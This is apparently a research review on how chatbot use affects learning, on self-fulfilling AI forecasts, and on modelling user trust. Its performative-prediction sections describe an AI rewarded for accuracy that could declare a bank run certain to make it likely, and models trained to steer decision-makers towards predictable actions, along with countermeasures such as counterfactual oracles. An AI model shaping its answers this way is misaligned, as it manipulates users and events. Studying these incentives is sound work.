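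Liu and colleagues then compared people by how they said they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful, because people chose how to use the AI, as Liu and colleagues point out. Those who said they didn't use it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, although both had worked without help. They must have been better at fractions or more motivated from the start, a difference that didn't show up on the three easy problems in the first test. Some of the difference between hint-seekers and answer-seekers could have the same explanation.

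The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. The AI group again did worse on the last three questions and skipped more of them. Ten minutes is too short for people to lose their reading skills, so the drop probably came from lower effort or annoyance at losing the AI. The control group may also have had a slight advantage, because its sidebar showed test-taking tips.

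Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before. This explanation fits the reading results well. But participants earned the same whether or not they solved the problems, and the researchers tested them only in the minutes after they lost access to the AI. A student who needs to pass an exam might get over the disappointment by the second question. The experiments show that using an AI can make people do less immediately afterwards, but not that it causes a lasting loss of skill or persistence.

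### Summaries and web links

In the UK trials, chatbots and search engines improved people's factual knowledge by about the same amount. But someone can recognize a true statement about vegetable gardens without being able to tell a friend how to plant one. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) studied this deeper knowledge in seven experiments with 10,462 people.

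*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more like other people's.

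To rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had given people less information, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 other people the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary. The summary still led to shallower knowledge by their measures. They found similar effects in another experiment that compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, so that both groups used the same company's search page. Adding web links to the AI's summaries didn't remove the difference either.

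infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators received the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research, and rated the advice from AI users as less helpful, informative and trustworthy. These ratings suggest that the AI users' advice was worse, not just shorter.

"Shallower knowledge" here means that people felt they had learned less and wrote thinner advice, not that they failed a test. The participants had no stake in the quality of their advice, so those with a summary could read it, write a few lines and leave. Melumad and Yun's results therefore don't show whether people learn less from each minute with a summary or just spend fewer minutes on it. That distinction is important for explaining the other studies.

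### Homework in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. The local education bureau supplied the students' exam scores, their homework scores and how long they spent on homework. In a June 2025 survey on when the students had started using generative AI, about 80% said they had used it.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than the average for students without it, and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%, a decline that a parent who saw only the homework would have missed.

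Students chose whether and when to start, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. For students who started in month g, the estimated effect in a later month t is

effect = (their average in month t − their average in month g − 1) − (the same change for students who never started).

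Suppose the new users' average falls from 100 to 82 while the never-users' average rises from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is −18 − 2 = −20. Subtracting each group's first average removes any lasting difference in ability between the groups, and subtracting the never-users' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a harder exam.

The method assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without AI, the users' scores would have changed in the same way as the never-users' scores. Nobody can test this directly, but the earlier scores support it, because the two groups' averages were almost identical and moved together before the users started. The groups also had similar family backgrounds. Changes to teachers' own exams don't seem to have hidden or created the effect, because scores on exams shared across the county fell by about as much.

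Parallel trends before students adopt AI can't rule out the effect of something else that happens at the same time. For example, a 14-year-old who gets a smartphone may install a chatbot and several games in the same week. Strömberg and colleagues have a good answer to this objection. In their data, only five students without AI ever had such a large fall over six months, even in the years when hardly anyone used AI. If phones or family troubles often caused falls of this size, more non-users should have had them. Smaller disruptions could still account for part of the estimate.

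The reported start dates are more worrying. Students who said they started using AI in October 2022 show a loss of around 25% by early 2023. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and China banned it, though some students got around the ban. Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots in the survey, launched in August 2023. It is hard to see which AI tool could have done these students' homework so well in the winter of 2022. Most users started much later, so this small group has little influence on the overall result, but a method that finds a large effect in this group may be measuring something other than the effect of AI.

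The size of the effect is also a reason for some caution. A fall of 1.4 standard deviations in the average across subjects would take a typical student from the middle of the range to about the 8th percentile. The fall in math alone, 0.84 standard deviations, would take the student to about the 20th. Yet the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of the students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students also used AI for other schoolwork, and that missing practice made later lessons harder to follow. Both are plausible, and the second would explain why the losses took about six months to build up.

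Strömberg and colleagues also looked at entrance exams, which matter more than a monthly test. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam. These estimates are less certain because each student takes such an exam only once or twice, so the researchers couldn't follow the scores month by month.

The losses fell mainly on students who seemed to be having the AI do their homework. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than even the quickest students without AI. These fast finishers had high homework scores and very low exam scores. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as them in exams, and their higher homework scores suggest that they were also using AI for the work. The two groups of AI users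 had similar scores before AI, so prior ability doesn't explain the difference. Motivation or stricter parents might, so making everyone spend an hour on homework wouldn't necessarily reverse the losses.

### Comparing problems instead of students

Another way to deal with students' choices is to compare different problems. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from ALEKS, an online math platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but some graph problems require moving parts of a plot on the screen, which was much harder to give to a chatbot. If AI is changing how students work, their work on the two kinds of problem should diverge after ChatGPT's release.

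Over eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. In a separate set of placement tests, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had become faster without AI, they would probably have sped up under supervision too, so this is strong evidence that many were using AI.

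The evidence on learning is weaker. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to a graph problem (plausible range 2% to 44%). A fall of 25% would lower a student's chance of solving a problem from 70% to about 64%.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain this, because the odds rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. That rise shows that students used AI during those tests, but it doesn't prove that earlier AI use caused the fall in the supervised ones. Students' reading might also have got worse over these years, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. AI use during study is still the more natural explanation, particularly given the Chinese results.

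### When access to AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite effect in a randomized experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All of them could use ordinary sources, and half could also use AI. Everyone then took a test, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, all without help. The students hadn't known there would be more tests.

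On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56.3% of the questions right (d = 0.28). A week later, they were ahead by 3.9 points (d = 0.21). The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that the gain lasted is modest.

Some of the gain on the first test also came from cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules during that test, and excluding those who admitted it reduced the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so it is more trustworthy, although its result is less certain.

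Contractor and Reyes read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users by whether the AI had explained things to them, done the work for them or both. The table shows how many standard deviations each group was above or below the students without AI.

| What the AI did | Share of users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
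| Explained | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The last row fits the idea that students who hand over the work produce an impressive essay and remember little of it. The table illustrates this idea but doesn't prove it, because the row covers only six or seven people (9% of the users), and they chose to work that way.

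### Tutors that hold back the answer

A stronger test assigns people at random to different versions of the same AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) did this with about 1,000 high-school students practicing math in Turkey. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a tutor version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, and others had no AI.

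Bastani and colleagues found that students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam that followed. A tutor version that gave hints almost eliminated the harm to exam scores. The students didn't choose which version they got, so the difference in exam scores between the two versions can't come from better students preferring hints. But students with the tutor didn't do clearly better on the exam than students without AI.

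Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, in which learners used the same AI but some were steered away from letting it do the work. Some experiments used a tutoring prompt or written guidance, and one required students to take notes. Steering raised later test scores in four of the six, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. In one of the others, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't improve their exam scores. So steering usually helps, but students can change how they use AI without learning more.

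A more basic problem is getting students to use the tutor. Strömberg and colleagues point out that free or cheap tutoring tools already exist in China, yet most of the students they studied used general chatbots. A tutor that doesn't give the answer works well in a classroom where it is the only AI available, but at home students can switch to a chatbot that does. Exams without AI may therefore change how students study more than a better tutor would, because they make copying less rewarding.

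### Why the results conflict

Contractor and Reyes distinguish between AI's effect on how long people spend learning and its effect on how much they learn in that time. Their experiment kept the time nearly constant. Students with AI had no better use for the time they saved on writing, so they spent more time reading and searching. Teenagers doing homework can stop once they have the answer, so AI may also reduce the time they spend learning.

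Some rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Middlebury students without AI went from 31% correct before the session to 56% after it, a gain of about 26 points. Those with AI gained about 33, or 28% more in the same time. The Chinese students cut their homework time by 30%. If AI had raised their learning per minute by 28% as well, they would have learned

1.28 × 0.70 = 0.90

times as much as before. A tool that makes every minute more productive can still leave people knowing less if they stop sooner. Real students who copy answers probably also learn less per minute, so the loss would be larger.

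*How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment that supports this explanation. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam with a cash incentive, and gave some of them an AI tutor to use while preparing. The students with the tutor learned more and didn't read the textbook any less.

The studies also tested different kinds of learning. An explanation of how gene editing works contains the facts a student needs for a test on gene editing, while the answer "5/16" doesn't help with the next fraction problem. Even so, the largest losses in China were in subjects that consist mainly of facts, such as politics and geography, at 27%, compared with 22% in science and math and 9% in Chinese. Students apparently learn facts by thinking about them as they do their homework, and copying lets them skip that step.

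A one-afternoon experiment could misjudge the harm over a school year in either direction. It could overstate the harm because Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of losing the AI, when their frustration would be at its strongest. It can also understate the harm, since the Chinese students needed months to become good at handing over their homework, and their losses grew as they got better at it.

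The studies differ so much that an average across them isn't very informative. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found a larger average gain of 0.53 in 12 trials of AI learning aids, but estimated that a new trial of the same kind could find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. Many experiments also test AI designed for teaching, which most people asking a chatbot for an answer aren't using.

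Better models won't solve this problem. The AI in Liu and colleagues' experiments already had the correct solutions, and people still did worse when they later worked without it. A more accurate chatbot reduces the harm from wrong answers, but it also makes copying more tempting.

### Skills people already have

Most of this evidence concerns people who were learning something for the first time or practicing a basic skill. They may never acquire the skill, which is different from losing it, as an accountant might if she hands over work she has done for twenty years.

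In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment with 52 experienced programmers who were learning a Python code library that was new to them. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a test of understanding and debugging, and they weren't significantly more productive. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of patent lawyers in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers probably know enough to see why the AI's draft is better than their own, or where it is worse. This is awkward for employers because junior staff most need to learn from the work.

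There is much less evidence that experts lose old skills. Liu and colleagues mention a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies that raised this concern, but it was observational. It would take an experiment lasting months or years to find out how quickly an unused skill fades, and whether occasional practice without AI is enough to keep it. (A later section considers what could happen to shared knowledge if many people learn less.)

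## Can giving an answer change whether it comes true?

A chatbot's answer can affect whether it comes true when it predicts what the user will do. If a man asks whether he will still be taking a tablet in a month, and the chatbot replies that most people in his position stop, he may stop too. In contrast, an answer about a fraction problem, the capital of Australia, or whether the tablet is causing his cough is right or wrong whatever anyone does with it.

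For many questions about what people will do, giving an answer can change what they do. A forecast of a bank run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once, can frighten people into starting one, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A forecast that a road will be clear can be self-defeating if it attracts enough drivers to block the road.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction. People must find the prediction credible, they must use it, the outcome must depend on how they use it, and the predicted outcome must happen as a result. If a chatbot tells one depositor that a bank will fail, its answer normally doesn't meet the third condition, because one withdrawal won't make the bank fail. The condition is easier to meet if many depositors get the same answer from the same few models, or if the question is about the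 user's own future.

### One correct forecast

Suppose a widely read AI system forecasts the share of depositors who will withdraw their money this week. If the forecast is f, the share who actually withdraw is

0.2 + 0.6f.

Suppose that when a system forecasts that a fraction f of people will withdraw, a fraction 0.2 + 0.6f actually do. A forecast of 20% then leads 32% to withdraw, and a forecast of 80% leads 68% to withdraw. The forecast is correct only if f = 0.2 + 0.6f, which gives f = 0.5, or 50%.

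On the road, a higher forecast keeps people away. If the share of drivers who take it is

0.9 − 0.6f,

a forecast of 90% leaves only 36% on the road. The one correct forecast is f = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. But Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that a correct public forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field. If the forecast is a percentage, the outcome can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so the forecast and outcome must be equal at some point in that range.

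A forecaster who doesn't know the formula can still find the correct forecast by using each week's outcome as the next week's forecast.

| Week | Forecast of withdrawals | Forecast of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 32% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 68% |
| 4 | 44% | 49% |
| 5 | 46% | 61% |

The bank forecast climbs towards 50%, while the road forecast swings above and below 56.25%. In both cases, the distance from the correct forecast shrinks by 40% each week.

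### Several correct forecasts

A steeper response can make more than one forecast correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

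| Forecast | Actual probability of a run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% |

The curve is S-shaped, so changing the forecast has the most effect in the middle. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if given, so the AI can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Whoever chooses the forecast is in effect choosing how likely the bank is to fail.

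If the newspaper updates its forecast from experience, the final forecast depends on the first one. Forecasts that start just below 60% drift down to 10%, and those that start just above it drift up to 90%.

### Stable and optimal predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. A prediction is performative if people act on it in ways that change the outcome it predicts. In one of the paper's examples, a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

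Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. The performative risk of θ is its average error on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good model:

- A stable model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces itself.
- An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on the data that it would produce.

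Suppose the probability of a run is now 0.2 + 0.6f, and a forecaster loses (1 − f)² if there is a run and f² if there isn't.

| Forecast | Actual probability of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The 50% forecast is stable because runs then happen half the time, so the data give no reason to change it. But it has the highest average error of any forecast, because an event that happens half the time is hard to predict. The forecasts with the lowest average error are 0% and 100%, although neither matches the actual chance of a run. Both get the same accuracy score, even though forecasting 0% makes a run unlikely and forecasting 100% makes one likely.

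*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which forecasts close to 50% are almost perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting the outcome, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would be right 99% of the time.

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

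ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ is the least that the error measure curves as the model's settings change, and β limits how fast the measure's slope can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is met when people's response is weaker than one for one. The response of 0.6 in the bank and road examples meets it, but the S-shaped curve doesn't because its slope reaches about 1.24 in the middle.

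When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose everyone avoids a road if the forecast chance of congestion is at least 50%, and everyone takes it otherwise. The retrained forecast then alternates between 0% and 100% forever. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that forecasters can make calibrated forecasts even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump, such as when school counselors help only students whose forecast falls below a cutoff. The method sometimes has to choose between forecasts at random, and calibrated forecasts may still be bad.

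### Why a reward for accuracy could favor self-fulfilling answers

In the newspaper example, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for the correct forecast of 60%. A forecast of 100% raises the probability of a run to 94.6%, so its average squared error is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that accounted for its own influence and chose its forecasts only to minimize this error would therefore say that a run was certain.

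This incentive differs from the incentive to agree with users, which systems can learn from user ratings, and it is less obvious how a chatbot would acquire it. Language models learn mostly from existing text, which their answers can't change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several possible ways. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might learn to aim for accuracy on historical data and keep that aim once its answers affect events. Or developers and customers might keep the models with the best records, some of which got them by making events more predictable, which a model can do without planning to.

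Ordinary retraining is less worrying in this respect. It takes the latest outcomes as given and fits the forecast to them, so it doesn't favor the more predictable of two stable outcomes. It can still settle on the 90% forecast if it starts from the wrong initial forecast.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the incentive with a "counterfactual oracle". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Theirs works as follows:

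1. Someone asks a question that a machine can later check, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle answers, and with a small probability the system hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
4. If the answer isn't hidden, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read it.

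The reward is therefore I × S, where S is the accuracy score and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because the reward is 0 whenever anyone sees the answer. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

The main drawback is that this prediction can be wrong once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on the answers people read.

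That error can be acceptable when the forecast is a warning. If 90% of drivers would take a road without a forecast, the oracle predicts 90%, most of them stay away, and the jam never forms. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. The same design is less helpful for the bank. If 20% of customers would withdraw their money without a forecast, the oracle predicts 20%, but 32% withdraw after seeing it.

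The oracle also learns slowly, since only hidden answers give it feedback. If the system hides one answer in 100, people have to ask 100 questions for each answer it learns from, and they never see that answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle when the first answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer. This restriction would be hard to enforce for chatbots, because hiding one user's answer about a bank does little if a million others have already read theirs.

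*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which the AI plans as if its answers will be hidden. People would still see every answer, but the accuracy of the answers would depend on how well the AI models a world where nobody sees them.

### Changing the score

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could make the AI report what it believes. They started with "proper" scoring rules, such as squared error, under which honesty gives the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the AI believes will happen once the forecast is out. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0% or 100%. In their simulations, errors of more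 than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For yes-or-no questions, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people respond to forecasts. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. An AI trained this way might predict badly where the stakes are low. The researchers also proved that every such rule has this problem, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even for yes-or-no questions, if several forecasts are correct, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest.

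Hudson considers an AI that predicts the results of several possible actions before someone chooses one. Suppose action A gives a good result 50% of the time and action B 25% of the time. B's result is easier to predict, so an AI rewarded for accuracy gains by understating A's chances so that the person chooses B. Hudson proposes using at least two AIs and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the others. An AI then gains nothing by steering the person towards B, because B is easier for the others to predict too.

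In a small simulation with eight actions, this kept models from learning to steer the decision-maker, and it reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The proof assumes that all the AIs have access to the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. The models learned to steer only because their training deliberately rewarded the effect of their predictions on the decision, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots learn to steer.

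### Faith in a predictor

People may also change their behavior because they believe an AI has predicted it, even if they don't know what it predicted. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory.

Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. The contents could no longer change, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. But someone who trusts the predictor may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find it full. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, as opposed to causal reasoning, which considers only what the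 choice can still affect.

| | Took only Box B, AI prediction | Took only Box B, random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 41% | 26% |
| Second study, no interaction beforehand | 45% | 15% |
| Second study, chat with the AI or trial draws beforehand | 42% | 15% |

In the two studies combined, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. Naito and Shirado put the loss of earnings at 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI predicted, but they compare the AI groups with people who always take both boxes. About 18% of people with the random device also gave up the dollar. After accounting for them, the loss due to the AI is roughly 6% to 25% of earnings.

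Trust in the AI's accuracy explains only part of this. Even for someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking Box B alone pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, and those who took one box trusted it about as much as those who took both. Some may have vaguely felt that the AI "knew" what they would do, and others may have misunderstood the game despite passing a comprehension check. The studies recorded what people chose, not how many futures they considered, so the idea that they considered fewer is an interpretation.

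Predictions by human experts can have the same effect. In a third study, which used imagined situations such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview, 27% of people made the equivalent choice when an AI had predicted their behavior, compared with 37% when a human expert had predicted it and 11% when there was no prediction.

In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result each time. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and two boxes for others. Its overall accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came mainly from the people for whom it always predicted two boxes. They kept finding Box B empty, so they could learn from the payoffs to take both boxes, without any faith in the AI. Still, 31% of these participants took only Box B in the final round, about twice the share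 who did so with a random device in the second study.

Unlike these AIs, the one in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) made real predictions. It was trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions about how much money to share with a stranger. Some participants saw its prediction of the range their gift would fall in. They weren't significantly more likely to choose an amount outside that range, but they gave less than people who saw no prediction. Those who especially dislike having their freedom restricted did move away from the prediction, by sharing less. So a personal prediction can push people away from the predicted choice as well as towards it.

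### Evidence outside the laboratory

Field evidence is thin, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to document a chatbot's answer coming true because the chatbot gave it in ordinary use. *AI-based forecasting and market expectations* (Beretta, Dianova and colleagues, 2025) considers whether easily available AI forecasts could shape what people expect central banks to do, but it offers a conceptual model without data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses real records of job-training assignments, though only to illustrate its mathematical results.

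A prediction may also influence the outcome without this showing in its track record. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy helps most.

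Suppose that with treatment, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumors go untreated, their survival rate falls to 25%. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 35, so the model now looks better at distinguishing who will survive. A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted 40% and only 25% survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often. If the hospital retrained the model on the new data, it would predict 25%, and a calibration check would no longer reveal the change.

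To find such effects, researchers have to vary the prediction and see whether the outcome changes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) takes this approach. A trial that Nguyen, Pham and Nguyen registered in April 2026, *AI Engagement, Belief Formation, and Human Capital Investment*, comes close to this for AI answers. It follows about 360 students to see whether using AI changes how likely they think they are to pass, whether they enroll in a harder course, and what grades they get. An overoptimistic AI might lead some students to take a course they then fail, while others might work harder and pass because they believed they could.

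## How can effects on users be modelled and measured?

To predict how an answer will affect someone, a researcher needs a user model. It has to contain the user's belief, their trust in the system, a rule for how an answer changes each, and a rule for when the user acts.

A simple version has three rules:

1. **Belief.** If the system affirms a claim, new odds = old odds × t / (1 − t), where t is the user's trust, meaning how likely the user thinks the system is to be right. This is Bayes' rule.
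2. **Action.** The user acts if the belief reaches some threshold.
3. **Trust.** When the user learns whether an answer was right, t becomes the share of right answers so far, with the starting trust counted as earlier experience, as in the benchmark that Biswas and colleagues used.

Suppose the man with the cough starts with 70% trust in a chatbot, and this starting trust carries as much weight as ten past answers. Over a year he has three new symptoms. Each time he is 60% sure that one of his medicines caused the symptom, and the chatbot agrees. He stops taking a medicine if he is at least 80% sure that it is the cause, and his doctor later tells him whether the chatbot was right.

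| Symptom | Trust before | Belief after the answer | What he does | Was the answer right? | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 7/10 = 70% | 78% | Keeps taking it | Yes | 8/11 = 73% |
| Rash | 73% | 80% | Stops | Yes | 9/12 = 75% |
| Headache | 75% | 82% | Stops | No | 9/13 = 69% |

He had the same hunch and got the same answer each time, so only his trust differed. Two right answers raised his trust just enough for him to act on a wrong one. That mistake lowered his trust, so a fourth answer of this kind would make him only 77% confident, and he would keep taking his medicine.

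Real people often don't change their beliefs at all, and they may come to trust a chatbot just because it agrees with them, which these rules don't allow for. A fuller model would also include users' confidence in their own judgment. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people relied more on an AI's advice when they had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI.

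### Inferring trust from behavior

The easiest way to measure people's trust in a system is to ask them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this in a model much like the one above, with users reporting their trust from 0 to 10 after each decision. But stated trust predicts behavior only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much people followed an AI's advice.

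Some researchers infer trust from what people do. In a hidden Markov model, each user is in one of a few trust states that researchers cannot observe directly. The state determines how likely the user is to follow the AI's advice, and experience can move the user from one state to another. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses two states, high and low trust, to model people who supervise a robot.

Suppose high-trust users follow advice 90% of the time and low-trust users 40%, and a new user is equally likely to be either. Under the model, she has a 65% chance of following the first piece of advice. Low-trust users are six times as likely as high-trust users to reject advice, so when she rejects it, the chance that she has high trust falls from 50% to 14%. She then learns that the advice was right. If that experience shifts 30% of low-trust users to high trust and 5% of high-trust users to low trust,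 her chance of having high trust rises to 39%, and her chance of following the next piece of advice is 60%.

In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) fitted such a model to data from 245 people, who each read 20 profiles and judged whether the person in each earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI gave advice that was right 15 times out of 20, and participants got feedback after every decision. The best version of the model had three trust states. It was better than five alternatives, including a model in which people weigh costs and benefits, at predicting whether individuals would follow the advice. Trust was slightly more stable for participants who lost more points for a mistake.

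Li and colleagues labeled the states low, medium and high after fitting the model, according to how often people in each state followed the AI. "Trust" here means whatever best predicts reliance, so it may not match what participants felt. One estimate is also counterintuitive. Among low-trust people who had followed the advice, those who got right advice were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to medium trust than those who got wrong advice. This is probably because low-trust people seldom follow advice, which leaves little data for the estimate.

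This kind of model needs a series of decisions from each person, with feedback. Li and colleagues warn that it may not work when people don't quickly learn whether the AI was right, as is usual with a chatbot.

### Sorting users into types

A single model of the average user can be wrong about almost everyone. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes a few types of decision-maker. The types differ in how they judge a case without the AI's advice, how bad they think a mistake would be, and how sensitive they are to the difference in expected payoff between following and rejecting the advice. The same person can switch types from one case to the next.

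Predictions about diabetes produced two types, and the one more averse to mistakes and more sensitive to payoffs made up 74% of the mix. Judgments about loans produced three types of roughly equal size.

| Decision | Correct predictions, model with types | Correct predictions, best of six alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Will this borrower default? | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Does this patient have diabetes? | 77.0% | 75.4% |
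| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 80.5% | 82.6% |

Lu and colleagues' claim that their model consistently does better than the alternatives holds for the probabilities it assigns to people's decisions, but the model gave the most correct predictions on only one of the three tasks.

However, the model needs only the details of each case, the AI's advice and confidence, and people's final decisions. It estimates people's unaided answers about as well as a model trained on real ones. Researchers could therefore make experiments more realistic by not asking people for a first answer.

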